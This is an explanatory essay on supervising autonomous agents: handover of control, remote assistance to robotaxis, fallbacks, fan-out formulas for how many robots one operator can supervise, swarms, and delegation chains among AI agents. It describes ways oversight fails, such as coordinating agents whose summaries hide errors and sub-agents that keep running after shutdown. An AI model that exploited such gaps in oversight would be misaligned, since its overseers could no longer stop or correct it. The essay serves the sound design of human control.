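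Both parts of this finding seem right. The operator should have been watching, but Uber's design depended on that, because nobody can respond to an alarm in 0.2 seconds. People are bad at keeping watch when little happens, so it was unwise to rely on her looking at the road in the few seconds that mattered.

### Who has control now

Even an attentive operator can fail if she is wrong about who is in control. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode and it is in another. Suppose the drone operator nudges the stick to move the drone away from the tower. She thinks she has taken over, but the software treats the nudge as a brief correction and steers the drone back to its route as soon as she lets go. She and the software are then steering against each other. With different software, the same nudge might switch off the function that holds the drone in place, and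 if she doesn't notice, neither she nor the software will be holding it there.

Aircraft have crashed after an autopilot function disengaged without the crew noticing, and after a pilot tried to take control while the autopilot was still engaged. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and thought the autopilot was holding their altitude. Someone had probably disengaged that function by bumping the control column, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades, killing about 100 people. At Nagoya in 1994, a China Airlines pilot who was trying to land accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He pushed the nose down while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. The aircraft eventually pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

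Pilots use a short spoken routine to hand over control so that one of them is always flying. The first pilot tells the second to take the controls, the second confirms having them, and the first acknowledges this. The first pilot keeps flying until the second confirms. A machine can follow the same rule. The simulated car in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment kept driving until the driver pulled a lever or pressed the brake, so it remained under control even if the driver did not respond.

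The handover also needs a deadline, because the driver may never confirm. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulated car whose driver was sometimes allowed to sleep. To hand over control, the car raised the seat, sounded a warning and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. If the time ran out, the car stopped.

In an emergency, a driver can't wait for a formal handover of control. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began before the assistance switched off, so the driver and the system were briefly both acting on the car. Designers have to decide whose input counts during this overlap and show clearly when it ends. Letting the brake override everything is a good rule for a car, but a light touch on the wheel is harder to interpret.

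### Stopping, correcting, advising or driving

Taking back the controls is only one way to intervene, and usually the most demanding. The drone operator has four main options:

| Intervention | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | She makes the drone hover while she finds out what is wrong. | It may be a bad place to stop. |
| Correct the goal | She tells it to stay ten metres from the concrete instead of five. | The drone may misapply the new instruction too. |
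| Remote assistance | She identifies the object ahead as loose plastic and suggests a way around it. | Her advice may be wrong. |
| Remote driving | She flies it with the stick, using the video. | The picture is late and incomplete. |

Stopping is usually the best first move if the machine can stop safely, because it gives the operator time to understand the problem. Giving the drone a new goal helps when it is flying well but doing the wrong job. The choice between the last two options has become a matter of public dispute for robotaxis.

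In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff help driverless vehicles from a distance. Six, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), answered that their staff only give advice. Waymo replied that its cars send a request to a remote worker when they meet an ambiguous situation. The worker might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to use it. The car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but has never used it outside training.

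Tesla was the exception in letting remote staff drive a car directly. According to its letter of 26 March 2026, they may do so as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that staff can move a car stuck in a dangerous place without waiting for someone to get there.

Delay is the usual objection to remote driving, and Waymo gives it as a reason for avoiding the practice. Waymo's typical delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car would travel about 1.3 metres at 10 mph, or four metres at 30 mph, between recording a hazard and receiving an operator's instant response. Tesla didn't disclose its delay, but its speed limit greatly reduces how far a car can travel before a response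 arrives.

A remote driver's limited view may be harder to fix. Futurism lists incomplete awareness of the surroundings among the risks of remote control, and Tesla's crashes seem to support this. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in Austin. In July 2025 a remote driver steered a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. By October 2026 Tesla had reported five such crashes to the US road safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In one, a car squeezing between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV hit the SUV at 0.4 mph, and in another, a car hit a dumpster at 1 mph.

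At 0.4 mph a car moves about five centimetres in 300 milliseconds, so delay alone hardly explains that collision. More likely, the driver couldn't judge the gap on a screen. We can't calculate a crash rate from the five crashes because Tesla won't disclose how often its staff drive remotely. Staff also take over in difficult places where the software can't proceed, so a driver in the car might have scraped the SUV too.

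Remote assistance avoids steering over a delayed link, but it doesn't remove human error. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies in the report had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it may have no way to check the answer.

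Markey's office also complains that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Futurism, thinks they withhold the numbers because publishing them would show how limited the systems are. Waymo calls its figures trade secrets and argues that raw counts mislead, since its cars often ask for help they turn out not to need. Waymo could address that problem by also publishing how many of the staff's answers its cars used, so it is a weak reason to withhold both figures.

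### When the link fails

Remote help of either kind requires a connection. Without one, the machine needs a fallback, which is a simple, safe behaviour for when the agent or its operator cannot continue. Aurora says that a truck should still be able to pull off the freeway safely if nobody answers its request. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over, and Motional's make a controlled stop or move to a safe position before stopping.

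Markey's office argues that a car depends on its remote staff if it has to pull over without them. The car does need them to finish some trips, but not necessarily to stay safe. The stronger objection is that a car in trouble may be unable to pull over without their advice.

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, offers a useful test for a fallback. A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end if no help would be enough. A Mars rover that detects a fault stays in a live state by keeping its battery charged, staying in contact with Earth and waiting for instructions. If the battery runs down and the rover can't recharge it, the rover is at a dead end because the engineers can no longer help it.

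By this test, the drone can hover only for a while. Suppose its battery is at 40%, it must land with at least 25%, and the flight home takes 9%. If hovering uses 3% a minute, it can wait two minutes for the operator before it has to leave. A car stopped at the kerb can wait much longer, but a railway crossing and the fast lane of a motorway are among the worst places for it to stop.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, because its wings need moving air to hold it up. If a large uncrewed aircraft loses its control link, it follows a route that its remote crew programmed beforehand. It may circle for a time in case the link returns, then fly to a landing site. Air traffic controllers need to know this plan so they can keep other aircraft out of the way. Some small passenger planes can now choose an airport and land by themselves if the pilot collapses.

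Shutting down a plant doesn't always make it safe. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still produces about 6% of its former heat at first and needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. Engineers therefore choose a fallback for each part of a plant. If the power fails, a spring might close the valve that supplies fuel to a burner but open the one that supplies cooling water.

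### Pause, takeover and undo in software

Pausing a software agent is usually safe because, unlike an aircraft in flight, it rarely has to keep operating. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption from takeover. Interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user does part of the work directly, for instance by using the web browser the agent was controlling.

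Some agents also have a watch mode, which requires the user to supervise while the agent works on a sensitive site such as a bank's. Feng and colleagues warn that the user may be present without paying attention. The Tempe crash exposed the same weakness, although someone supervising an agent on a web page usually has more time to intervene than someone supervising a car.

Pausing an agent partway through a task can be less safe than letting it finish. Suppose a programmer stops an agent after it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new database. Neither database is complete, and a customer who places an order may end up in both or in neither. Database software can avoid this problem by treating the whole move as one transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves everything as it was. But an agent that works across several companies' websites usually has no such protection.

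Handing work back to a software agent also takes some care. If the programmer edits a file while the agent is paused, the agent's record still contains the old version. Unless the agent reads the file again, it may overwrite her correction.

An operator can undo an agent's action only if the software has kept what it needs to restore the earlier state. A coding tool that saves each file before the agent changes it can bring the old files back. It can't recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again. The operator can still limit the damage, for example by changing the password or refunding a mistaken payment, but these are new actions that may come too late.

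An operator can't press a pause button in time to stop a command that deletes the only copy of a database in a fifth of a second. The software must either require approval for such irreversible actions or delay them long enough for the operator to notice.

Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Twenty seconds is often enough for a person who spots a mistake just after pressing "send". But if an agent writes the messages and its user checks in briefly every half hour, a 20-second hold gives her only about a 1% chance of seeing any given message while she can still stop it. If the program held each message for half an hour, she could check every one before it was sent.

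## How many agents one operator can supervise

An operator who checks an agent only once every half hour has time to supervise others in between. The power station might therefore buy more drones, assign each to its own tower, and ask her to supervise them all. How many she can handle depends on how long a drone works well without her and how long she needs to correct it.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

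In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise effectively at once, based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long she must attend to the robot before she can leave it again, including the time she spends working out what is wrong.

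Suppose a drone flies for a neglect time *NT* and then needs the operator for an interaction time *IT*. The whole cycle lasts *NT* + *IT*, so the drone takes up a fraction *IT* / (*NT* + *IT*) of her time. She can keep adding drones until these fractions add up to one, which gives

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

If each drone can fly for nine minutes without its operator and then needs her for one minute, it takes up a tenth of her time, so she can supervise ten. After serving the first drone, she spends a minute on each of the other nine and comes back to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

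Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the fan-out to 19. But the two times are often linked. A drone that accepts very detailed instructions might fly alone for 18 minutes, but if the operator needs two minutes to write them, the fan-out is still ten. Olsen and Goodrich also note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This does not help an operator who wants the job done quickly.

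Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and on the lowest level of performance the operator will accept. A drone flying among cranes will need her attention sooner than one in open air. The task may also limit the number of useful drones before her attention does. If the station has four towers and each has room for only one drone, a fifth drone adds nothing. Olsen and Goodrich call this limit task saturation.

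### Waiting for the operator

The operator can supervise ten drones only if they need her one after another and she always notices which one is next. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time *WT* that a drone spends waiting for her:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

With an average wait of 1.25 minutes, this gives 9 / 2.25 + 1 = 5 drones, half as many as without the wait.

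A drone may have to wait because its operator is busy with another drone or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. To compare these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The scheduling software ranged from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when she hadn't noticed that one was waiting. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

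Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. People struggled with a version that highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked the drones. Unnoticed waits clearly matter, but the differences between versions are uncertain because only three people used each one.

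The formula itself is harder to defend because it counts each minute a drone waits as a minute of the operator's time. That makes sense when she is idle because she hasn't noticed that the drone is in trouble. But when a drone waits in a queue while she helps another, the formula counts the same time twice, as waiting and as interaction.

A standard queueing model shows the difference. Suppose each drone needs help at random times, on average nine minutes after the operator last helped it. The operator notices at once but helps only one drone at a time, taking a minute on average.

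| Drones | Average wait | Share of time the operator is busy | Drones not waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 minutes | 48% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.25 minutes | 71% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 minutes | 83% | 8.3 |
| 15 | 5.3 minutes | 98% | 9.8 |

With eight drones in this example, the average wait is 1.25 minutes and the operator is still free 29% of the time, although the formula would allow her only five drones. Going from ten drones to 15 more than doubles the wait and adds only 1.5 drones that are working or getting her help. She should probably supervise well under ten, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time.

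Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas against people's performance. Twelve people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects, and had eight minutes to get the robots out. Teams of six and eight robots collected the most objects but lost more robots, so the best team size was between four and six.

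No formula consistently predicted how many robots one operator could supervise. Olsen and Goodrich's formula gave higher estimates when researchers took the measurements with more robots per operator. The version that includes waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, so it did not work as the upper limit Cummings and Mitchell had proposed.

Much of the trouble came from neglect time, which depended on team size. With two robots, people had little to do and kept changing the robots' routes, but with eight they left each robot alone for longer and sent robots deeper into the maze. An engineer who measures neglect time with one drone and one attentive operator may therefore learn little about how that drone will perform in a team of eight.

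### Switching and coordination

Interaction time may also change with team size. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling that robot's situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. They expect choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grows.

Even a small effect of this kind accumulates as the team grows. Suppose each interaction with a drone takes one minute, plus three seconds for every other drone in the team. With seven drones, each interaction takes 1.3 minutes and Olsen and Goodrich's formula gives a fan-out of 7.9, so the operator can manage all seven. Adding an eighth raises the interaction time to 1.35 minutes and lowers the fan-out to 7.7, which is too low for a team of eight.

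Crandall and Cummings found that interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But people with more robots were worse at picking the one that most needed help, so a larger team may make operators' choices worse rather than slower. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure switching time separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when she had understood its situation.

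These formulas also assume that the agents work independently, but some jobs require them to work together. Suppose the towers are in deep shade, so each drone with a camera needs another drone to light the concrete. If either drone needs help, both have to stop. If each drone needs help at random, after nine minutes on average, one of the pair will need it after 4.5 minutes on average. If the operator then takes two minutes to get both back into position, the formula gives 4.5 / 2 + 1, or 3.25 pairs. She can therefore run three pairs, or six drones instead of ten. Software that automatically kept the lamp in the right place would restore most of the lost capacity.

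### What the operator believes

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They gave a simulated robot a random starting place and goal, and timed how long it kept going. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. People redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems.

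*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the highest possible fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between estimate and ability grows. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both predicted more robots than people could supervise, and the new model was more accurate.

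If the drone can fly alone for nine minutes but the operator comes back after four, her fan-out is five drones instead of ten. If she thinks it can fly alone for 15 minutes, it may spend six of those minutes stuck or off course. In either case, the company could raise her fan-out without changing the drone by helping her learn what it can do.

This finding seems to conflict with Crandall and Cummings's, in which the formula with waiting time predicted too few robots. They had measured neglect time from what people did, so it already reflected some of the early interventions. It is safest to treat a calculated fan-out as a starting point for tests with real operators, since it could be too high or too low.

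### One commander and a hundred robots

Some operators have worked with far larger teams than these formulas suggest. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes, based on a field exercise that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. There, a single commander directed ground robots and drones as they searched a mock town for hidden targets.

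The commander sat out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander chose tactics, which are much like plays, instead of steering individual robots. For example, an order to survey a building went to software that could pick suitable robots nearby, which then planned their own routes.

On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, up to 30 of them simulated, over a two-hour shift, though not necessarily all at once. The shift opened with a plan of eight tactics, each for many vehicles, so at first the commander had eight things to follow instead of dozens. This probably explains most of the difference between the hundred robots here and the four to six in the maze.

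The grouping broke down when individual robots got into trouble. After a mass launch, many blocked each other, and the commander had to issue extra orders to get them moving. Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Workload exceeded their overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts they recorded, but in only 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%). During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching, 16% of estimates exceeded it. The longest overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

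These workload figures are rough. Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with a model because no eye tracker fitted under the headset, and stress seems to have inflated some of the estimates. The two commanders had helped develop the system, and other people on site changed batteries and monitored safety. The robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so the commander could accept losing some. The exercise provides good evidence that a trained person can direct a large group by giving a few orders at a time, but little evidence about whether one person could keep a hundred passenger vehicles safe.

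A team's size can also change during a job, as drones run out of battery or join from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the workload.

When the number of drones had just risen slightly, people generally rated the workload the same as or lower than when it had stayed constant. When it had just fallen slightly, they tended to rate the workload the same or higher, as if they still felt the effort of following the larger group. Both effects faded when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. These results modestly support giving an operator extra drones a few at a time. However, the participants did not control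 the drones, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this kind of watching.

### Why staffing ratios are hard to compare

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, which looks impressive beside most of the ratios above.

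The assistants share a pool of requests rather than supervising 43 cars each. An assistant answers one request, then returns to the pool for the next, and nobody watches a particular car between requests. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo says some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean.

The fleet also includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo reports that its fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars are moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. Counting only moving cars almost halves the ratio of cars to assistants, even though the assistants' work is the same.

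| Setting | Agents per person | What the person does | Who or what does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Cummings's maze | 4 to 6 at best | Directs each robot and helps it pick up objects | The robots find their own paths |
| DARPA exercise | 103 over a shift, some simulated | Gives orders to groups | Software assigns robots, and a crew looks after them |
| Hunt and colleagues' clips | 4 to 24 | Spots a missing drone | Nobody has to control anything |
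| Waymo | About 43 in the fleet | Answers requests from a shared pool | The cars drive and resolve most questions themselves |

NASA and Wisk, a company developing air taxis with no pilot on board, used a much lower ratio in a 2026 simulation, with one supervisor for three aircraft. An aircraft can't pull over while it waits for an answer, which is a good reason to give each supervisor fewer of them. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that NASA and Wisk's automation is worse than Waymo's.

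A fair comparison requires knowing how often each agent needs a person, how long the person takes, how long the agent can safely wait, and what happens if nobody answers. The companies that Markey's office questioned keep secret how often their vehicles need help, and Waymo gives its average response time only as "a matter of seconds". Waymo also treats its ratios of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the public figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 operators give about 43 vehicles per operator. A regulator who wanted to cap the ratio would first have to decide which cars and which staff to count.

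### When many agents need help at once

A ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when one event affects every agent. Suppose a sudden fog makes all ten drones request help in the same minute. The operator still needs a minute for each, so the average wait is 4.5 minutes and the last drone waits nine. If each has enough battery to hover for two minutes before it must leave, she can help three, and the other seven have to fly home. They miss some photographs, but this is safe because flying home is a fallback that doesn't need her.

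Like fog, a failure in shared equipment can make many robots need attention at once. During the first hour and a half of one shift in the DARPA exercise, the network that linked the robots kept failing. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every vehicle.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

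The company has not said how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, but invented figures can show how such a backlog grows. Suppose a centre has ten assistants who each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. Normally 14 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are busy 70% of the time. Then a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute for ten minutes. The backlog grows by ten a minute until 100 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue then waits five minutes. When requests return to normal, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only six a minute, so they need almost 17 minutes to clear it.

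This surge adds less than 1% to the day's requests, so a manager who checked only the daily average would conclude that the centre had plenty of staff.

Waymo's own figures support this. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every one had produced a 30-second request, 70 assistants could have answered them all in about 50 minutes. The total number of requests that day therefore does not explain the delays. The requests probably came in bunches or took much longer than usual to answer, or something else slowed the replies.

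Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so some robotaxis may have had trouble reaching an assistant. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis also blocking one another. An assistant may have to free one car before the next can move, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately. A stuck car can also cause new requests from the cars behind it, so a slow answer can lengthen the queue.

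Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who helped devise the formula that includes waiting time, concluded that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman's description seems fair, but the software also contributed because it determined when the cars requested remote assistance.

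A company can prepare for a surge by giving its operators fewer agents than they could handle on a normal day. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for simulated bombs with a team of robots, some working alone and others in pairs. Each member of a pair controlled over a third fewer robots than someone working alone. In the harder version, which added mines and more robots, members of pairs also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander, so they had attention to spare. But pairs needed more labour per bomb, since in the easier version two people found about seven bombs on average and one person found five.

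Extra staff would be expensive for a surge that comes once a year, and sharing them among cities helps only if the trouble stays in one city. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests, and is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably cheaper, because it lengthens the cars' neglect time just when they would all need help.

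It also removes some of the checks that Waymo had added "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small. Those checks had worked in smaller power cuts, so the company had little warning that they would fail in a large one. The new information will help with the next power cut. After an earthquake, though, the cars could encounter cracked roads and fallen wires, and the phone network might be down.

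## Supervising systems too complex for one person to follow

Extra staff and fewer requests help a supervisor who is short of time, but some systems are hard to supervise even with plenty of time. When robotaxis blocked one another in San Francisco, nobody had instructed them to. An assistant dealing with one car at a time could easily have missed why the whole street had stopped.

### Why the whole is hard to follow

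Size is part of the difficulty. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could get in each other's way, and a hundred form 4,950. Small groups can also behave unexpectedly. Suppose each of the power station's drones must stay ten metres from any other drone, and three return to the same landing pad at once. Each backs away from the other two, so none lands. Engineers call such group behaviour emergent. The operator won't find the fault by inspecting any one drone, because each has followed its instructions.

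An operator can learn the habits of a fixed group of agents, but her experience goes out of date if members come and go or learn while they work. Rueß imagines a customer who designs a pair of shoes and puts the job out to bid. Factories and carriers, some autonomous, compete for parts of the job, so a different group may make each pair. Rueß expects such federations to learn during operation and behave in largely unpredictable ways. A table in the paper lists human control as "Yes" for today's embedded systems and "Increasingly no" for these federations. Rueß warns that there will less often be a responsible person to fall back on.

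That was a forecast, and in 2022 Rueß considered learning during operation still impossible for safety-critical uses. The answer "increasingly no" also covers two different kinds of control, predicting what a system will do and being able to limit or stop it. The customer can't predict who will make the shoes, but can still cap the price and cancel the order. Supervisors of very complex systems have to give up a good deal of prediction, so being able to limit and stop those systems matters more.

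### From separate agents to swarms

By 2001, researchers had mostly studied people controlling two to ten agents. That year, Lee's *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* described how the supervisor's job changes as the number of agents grows. At first she has a few separate machines that do what she asks, and she connects their work herself. Later she has several agents that change mode in response to her, their surroundings and each other. She then has to check that their joint behaviour is productive, and can easily mistake which mode one of them is in.

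An operator supervising a swarm of hundreds of simple agents can't easily predict the group's behaviour from that of its members. She has to divide her attention between the group and its members, and can miss a problem at one level while she watches the other. For example, each drone in a search might fly perfectly while the swarm crowds into the north end of the site. Lee expected the division of labour to emerge as the people and the swarm adapt to each other, rather than being fixed by a designer or chosen by an operator.

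Lee based the argument largely on ants and bees and reported no experiments on people supervising swarms. Large numbers of agents don't always lead to this kind of supervision. In the DARPA exercise, the commander deployed about a hundred vehicles by giving orders to groups, much as an officer would.

### Five ways to arrange the supervision

Each of the following arrangements passes less information between layers, so the person does not have to follow everything. The choice among them therefore depends partly on what she can safely miss.

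| Arrangement | What goes down | What comes up | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of controllers | Targets and limits | Measurements and alarms | Faults that a lower level hides or can't report |
| One coordinating agent | A goal in ordinary language | Summaries, conflicts, requests for approval | Whatever the coordinator omits or gets wrong |
| Several people and programs | Responsibility for one part each | An account of each part | Problems that cross the boundaries |
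| Swarm with shared parameters | A few settings for all the agents | The overall pattern | Why a particular agent acted as it did |
| Coactive team | Directions, advice and help | The machine's state, intentions and needs | Whatever the designers did not expect the partners to need |

Electricity grids use a hierarchy. A control centre tells power stations how much to generate, and fast controllers at each station adjust the turbines. A hierarchy suits a process that engineers understand well, because each level can work at its own speed and the people at the top needn't follow every valve. The main objection is that the people at the top know only what the system reports to them. In August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning. For over an hour its operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was fine, while power lines failed.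 The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

A coordinating agent can handle requests that no one built into a hierarchy. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for rescue work and for monitoring critical sites. The operator might ask to see the eastern tree line. The coordinator splits up the request, a spatial agent finds the place on a map, and a swarm agent picks the drones and prepares the command. A fourth agent tracks scheduled tasks. The operator previews and approves the flight before any drone moves, and a fifth agent summarises the result. The coordinator also uses these summaries as context for later commands, so an error in one could mislead the operator and carry into the next plan.

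*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) hides more of the detail. In its example of a trip to San Francisco, the user first agrees on goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The coordinator assigns the work to other agents and hides the assignments unless the user opens them. A checker flags conflicts, such as one between the outbound flight and an evening show, and only the affected work pauses.

OrchVis scores each goal by adding the share of essential conditions met to a weighted share of the desirable ones. A result that misses an essential condition can therefore score higher than one that meets them all. With a weight of 0.5, meeting three of four essential conditions and every desirable one scores 1.25, while meeting every essential condition and no desirable ones scores 1. The user should first check whether the agents achieved the goal, which the software reports separately.

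Coordinators work best on varied jobs whose results a person can check herself, but she sees everything through the coordinator. Zhou had not yet tested OrchVis with users. Merritt and colleagues demonstrated live control but did not measure how well people supervise with it. They warn that strong alerts can make an operator focus on one problem and lose track of the rest of the system.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that a central coordinator is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck. They favour markets in which agents bid for tasks, much like those in Rueß's factories. A market can keep working when one agent fails, but it can also pass a task back and forth between barely qualified agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and rising fees to prevent this, but a human supervisor would still have no single place from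 which to monitor the system.

Control rooms often divide a complex system among several people and programs. The best reason to do this is that each can handle one part well, but problems can arise where their responsibilities meet. In July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend just as their onboard collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. The controller did not know about the system's instruction. The crew obeyed the controller, the other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the collision killed 71 people. Both the controller and the software were meant to keep the aircraft apart, and the rules did not make clear enough whose instruction took priority.

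A swarm can work without a coordinator, as ants do when they find food by following and strengthening each other's trails. Lee suggests that people could steer artificial swarms by adjusting the strength of this feedback and the amount of random variation. In a swarm of drones searching for gas leaks, stronger feedback would gather more drones quickly where one detects gas, but they would search less thoroughly and might miss a second leak. This approach suits cheap, replaceable agents covering a large area, but it is a poor fit for a power station, because the operator can't move one drone away from a worker using settings that apply to the whole swarm. She also sees the effect of a new setting only after the swarm has adapted, and may overcorrect in the meantime.

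Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, argue that close collaboration takes more than splitting work into tasks and assigning them, because people and machines often depend on each other within the same task. Some of this interdependence is hard, meaning that the work can't go on without the other's help. If a drone must not fly over people but can't recognise them, it depends on someone who can. Other interdependence is soft, meaning that the help is useful but not essential, such as an operator's warning that the wind is about to change. Johnson and colleagues recommend that designers let each side observe the other's state, predict its actions and influence them.

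Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who uses a guide dog to navigate also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Coactive design is therefore most attractive for difficult, unfamiliar jobs with few machines. Johnson's institute used it in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest, and came first among 26 teams. The result is encouraging, though we can't tell how much of it was due to the design method rather than other things the team did well. The main objection is that partnership takes attention, so nobody can partner with a hundred drones. An operator could work this way with the one drone doing the hardest job and leave the others to a coordinator.

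### Delegation chains

A coordinator may delegate part of a job to an agent, which then delegates some of it to another. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. A has an agreement only with B and may have no access to C, so B checks C's work, signs a report on it, and sends it to A with B's own results. For example, B might report that C finished the subtask with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of processor time.

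The signature proves who issued the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that 0.87 is right. Agent A is relying on B to inspect work as well as do it, and Tomašev and colleagues propose that an independent party certify B's checking methods.

They also want permissions to shrink at each step. The power station's operator might let a coordinator send drones anywhere inside the fence. The coordinator might then give an inspection agent access to the second tower only, and that agent might let a third one read the photographs but not use the flight controls. Someone who tricks the third agent can't use it to crash a drone. Stopping a chain also takes care, because the agents lower down may keep running after the one that started them has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing the shutdown down the chain and giving each agent a time limit in case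 the signal never arrives.

Preserving the operator's meaning is harder than limiting permissions. She asks for sharp photographs, the coordinator asks for the highest possible detail, and the inspection agent sends the drone as close as the rules allow on a gusty day. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions an agent carries out without question, and warn that small misunderstandings pass from agent to agent within it. If each handover preserved her meaning 95% of the time, five in a row would preserve it 77% of the time. Agents that question ambiguous requests would help, and so would checking the final result against her original words.

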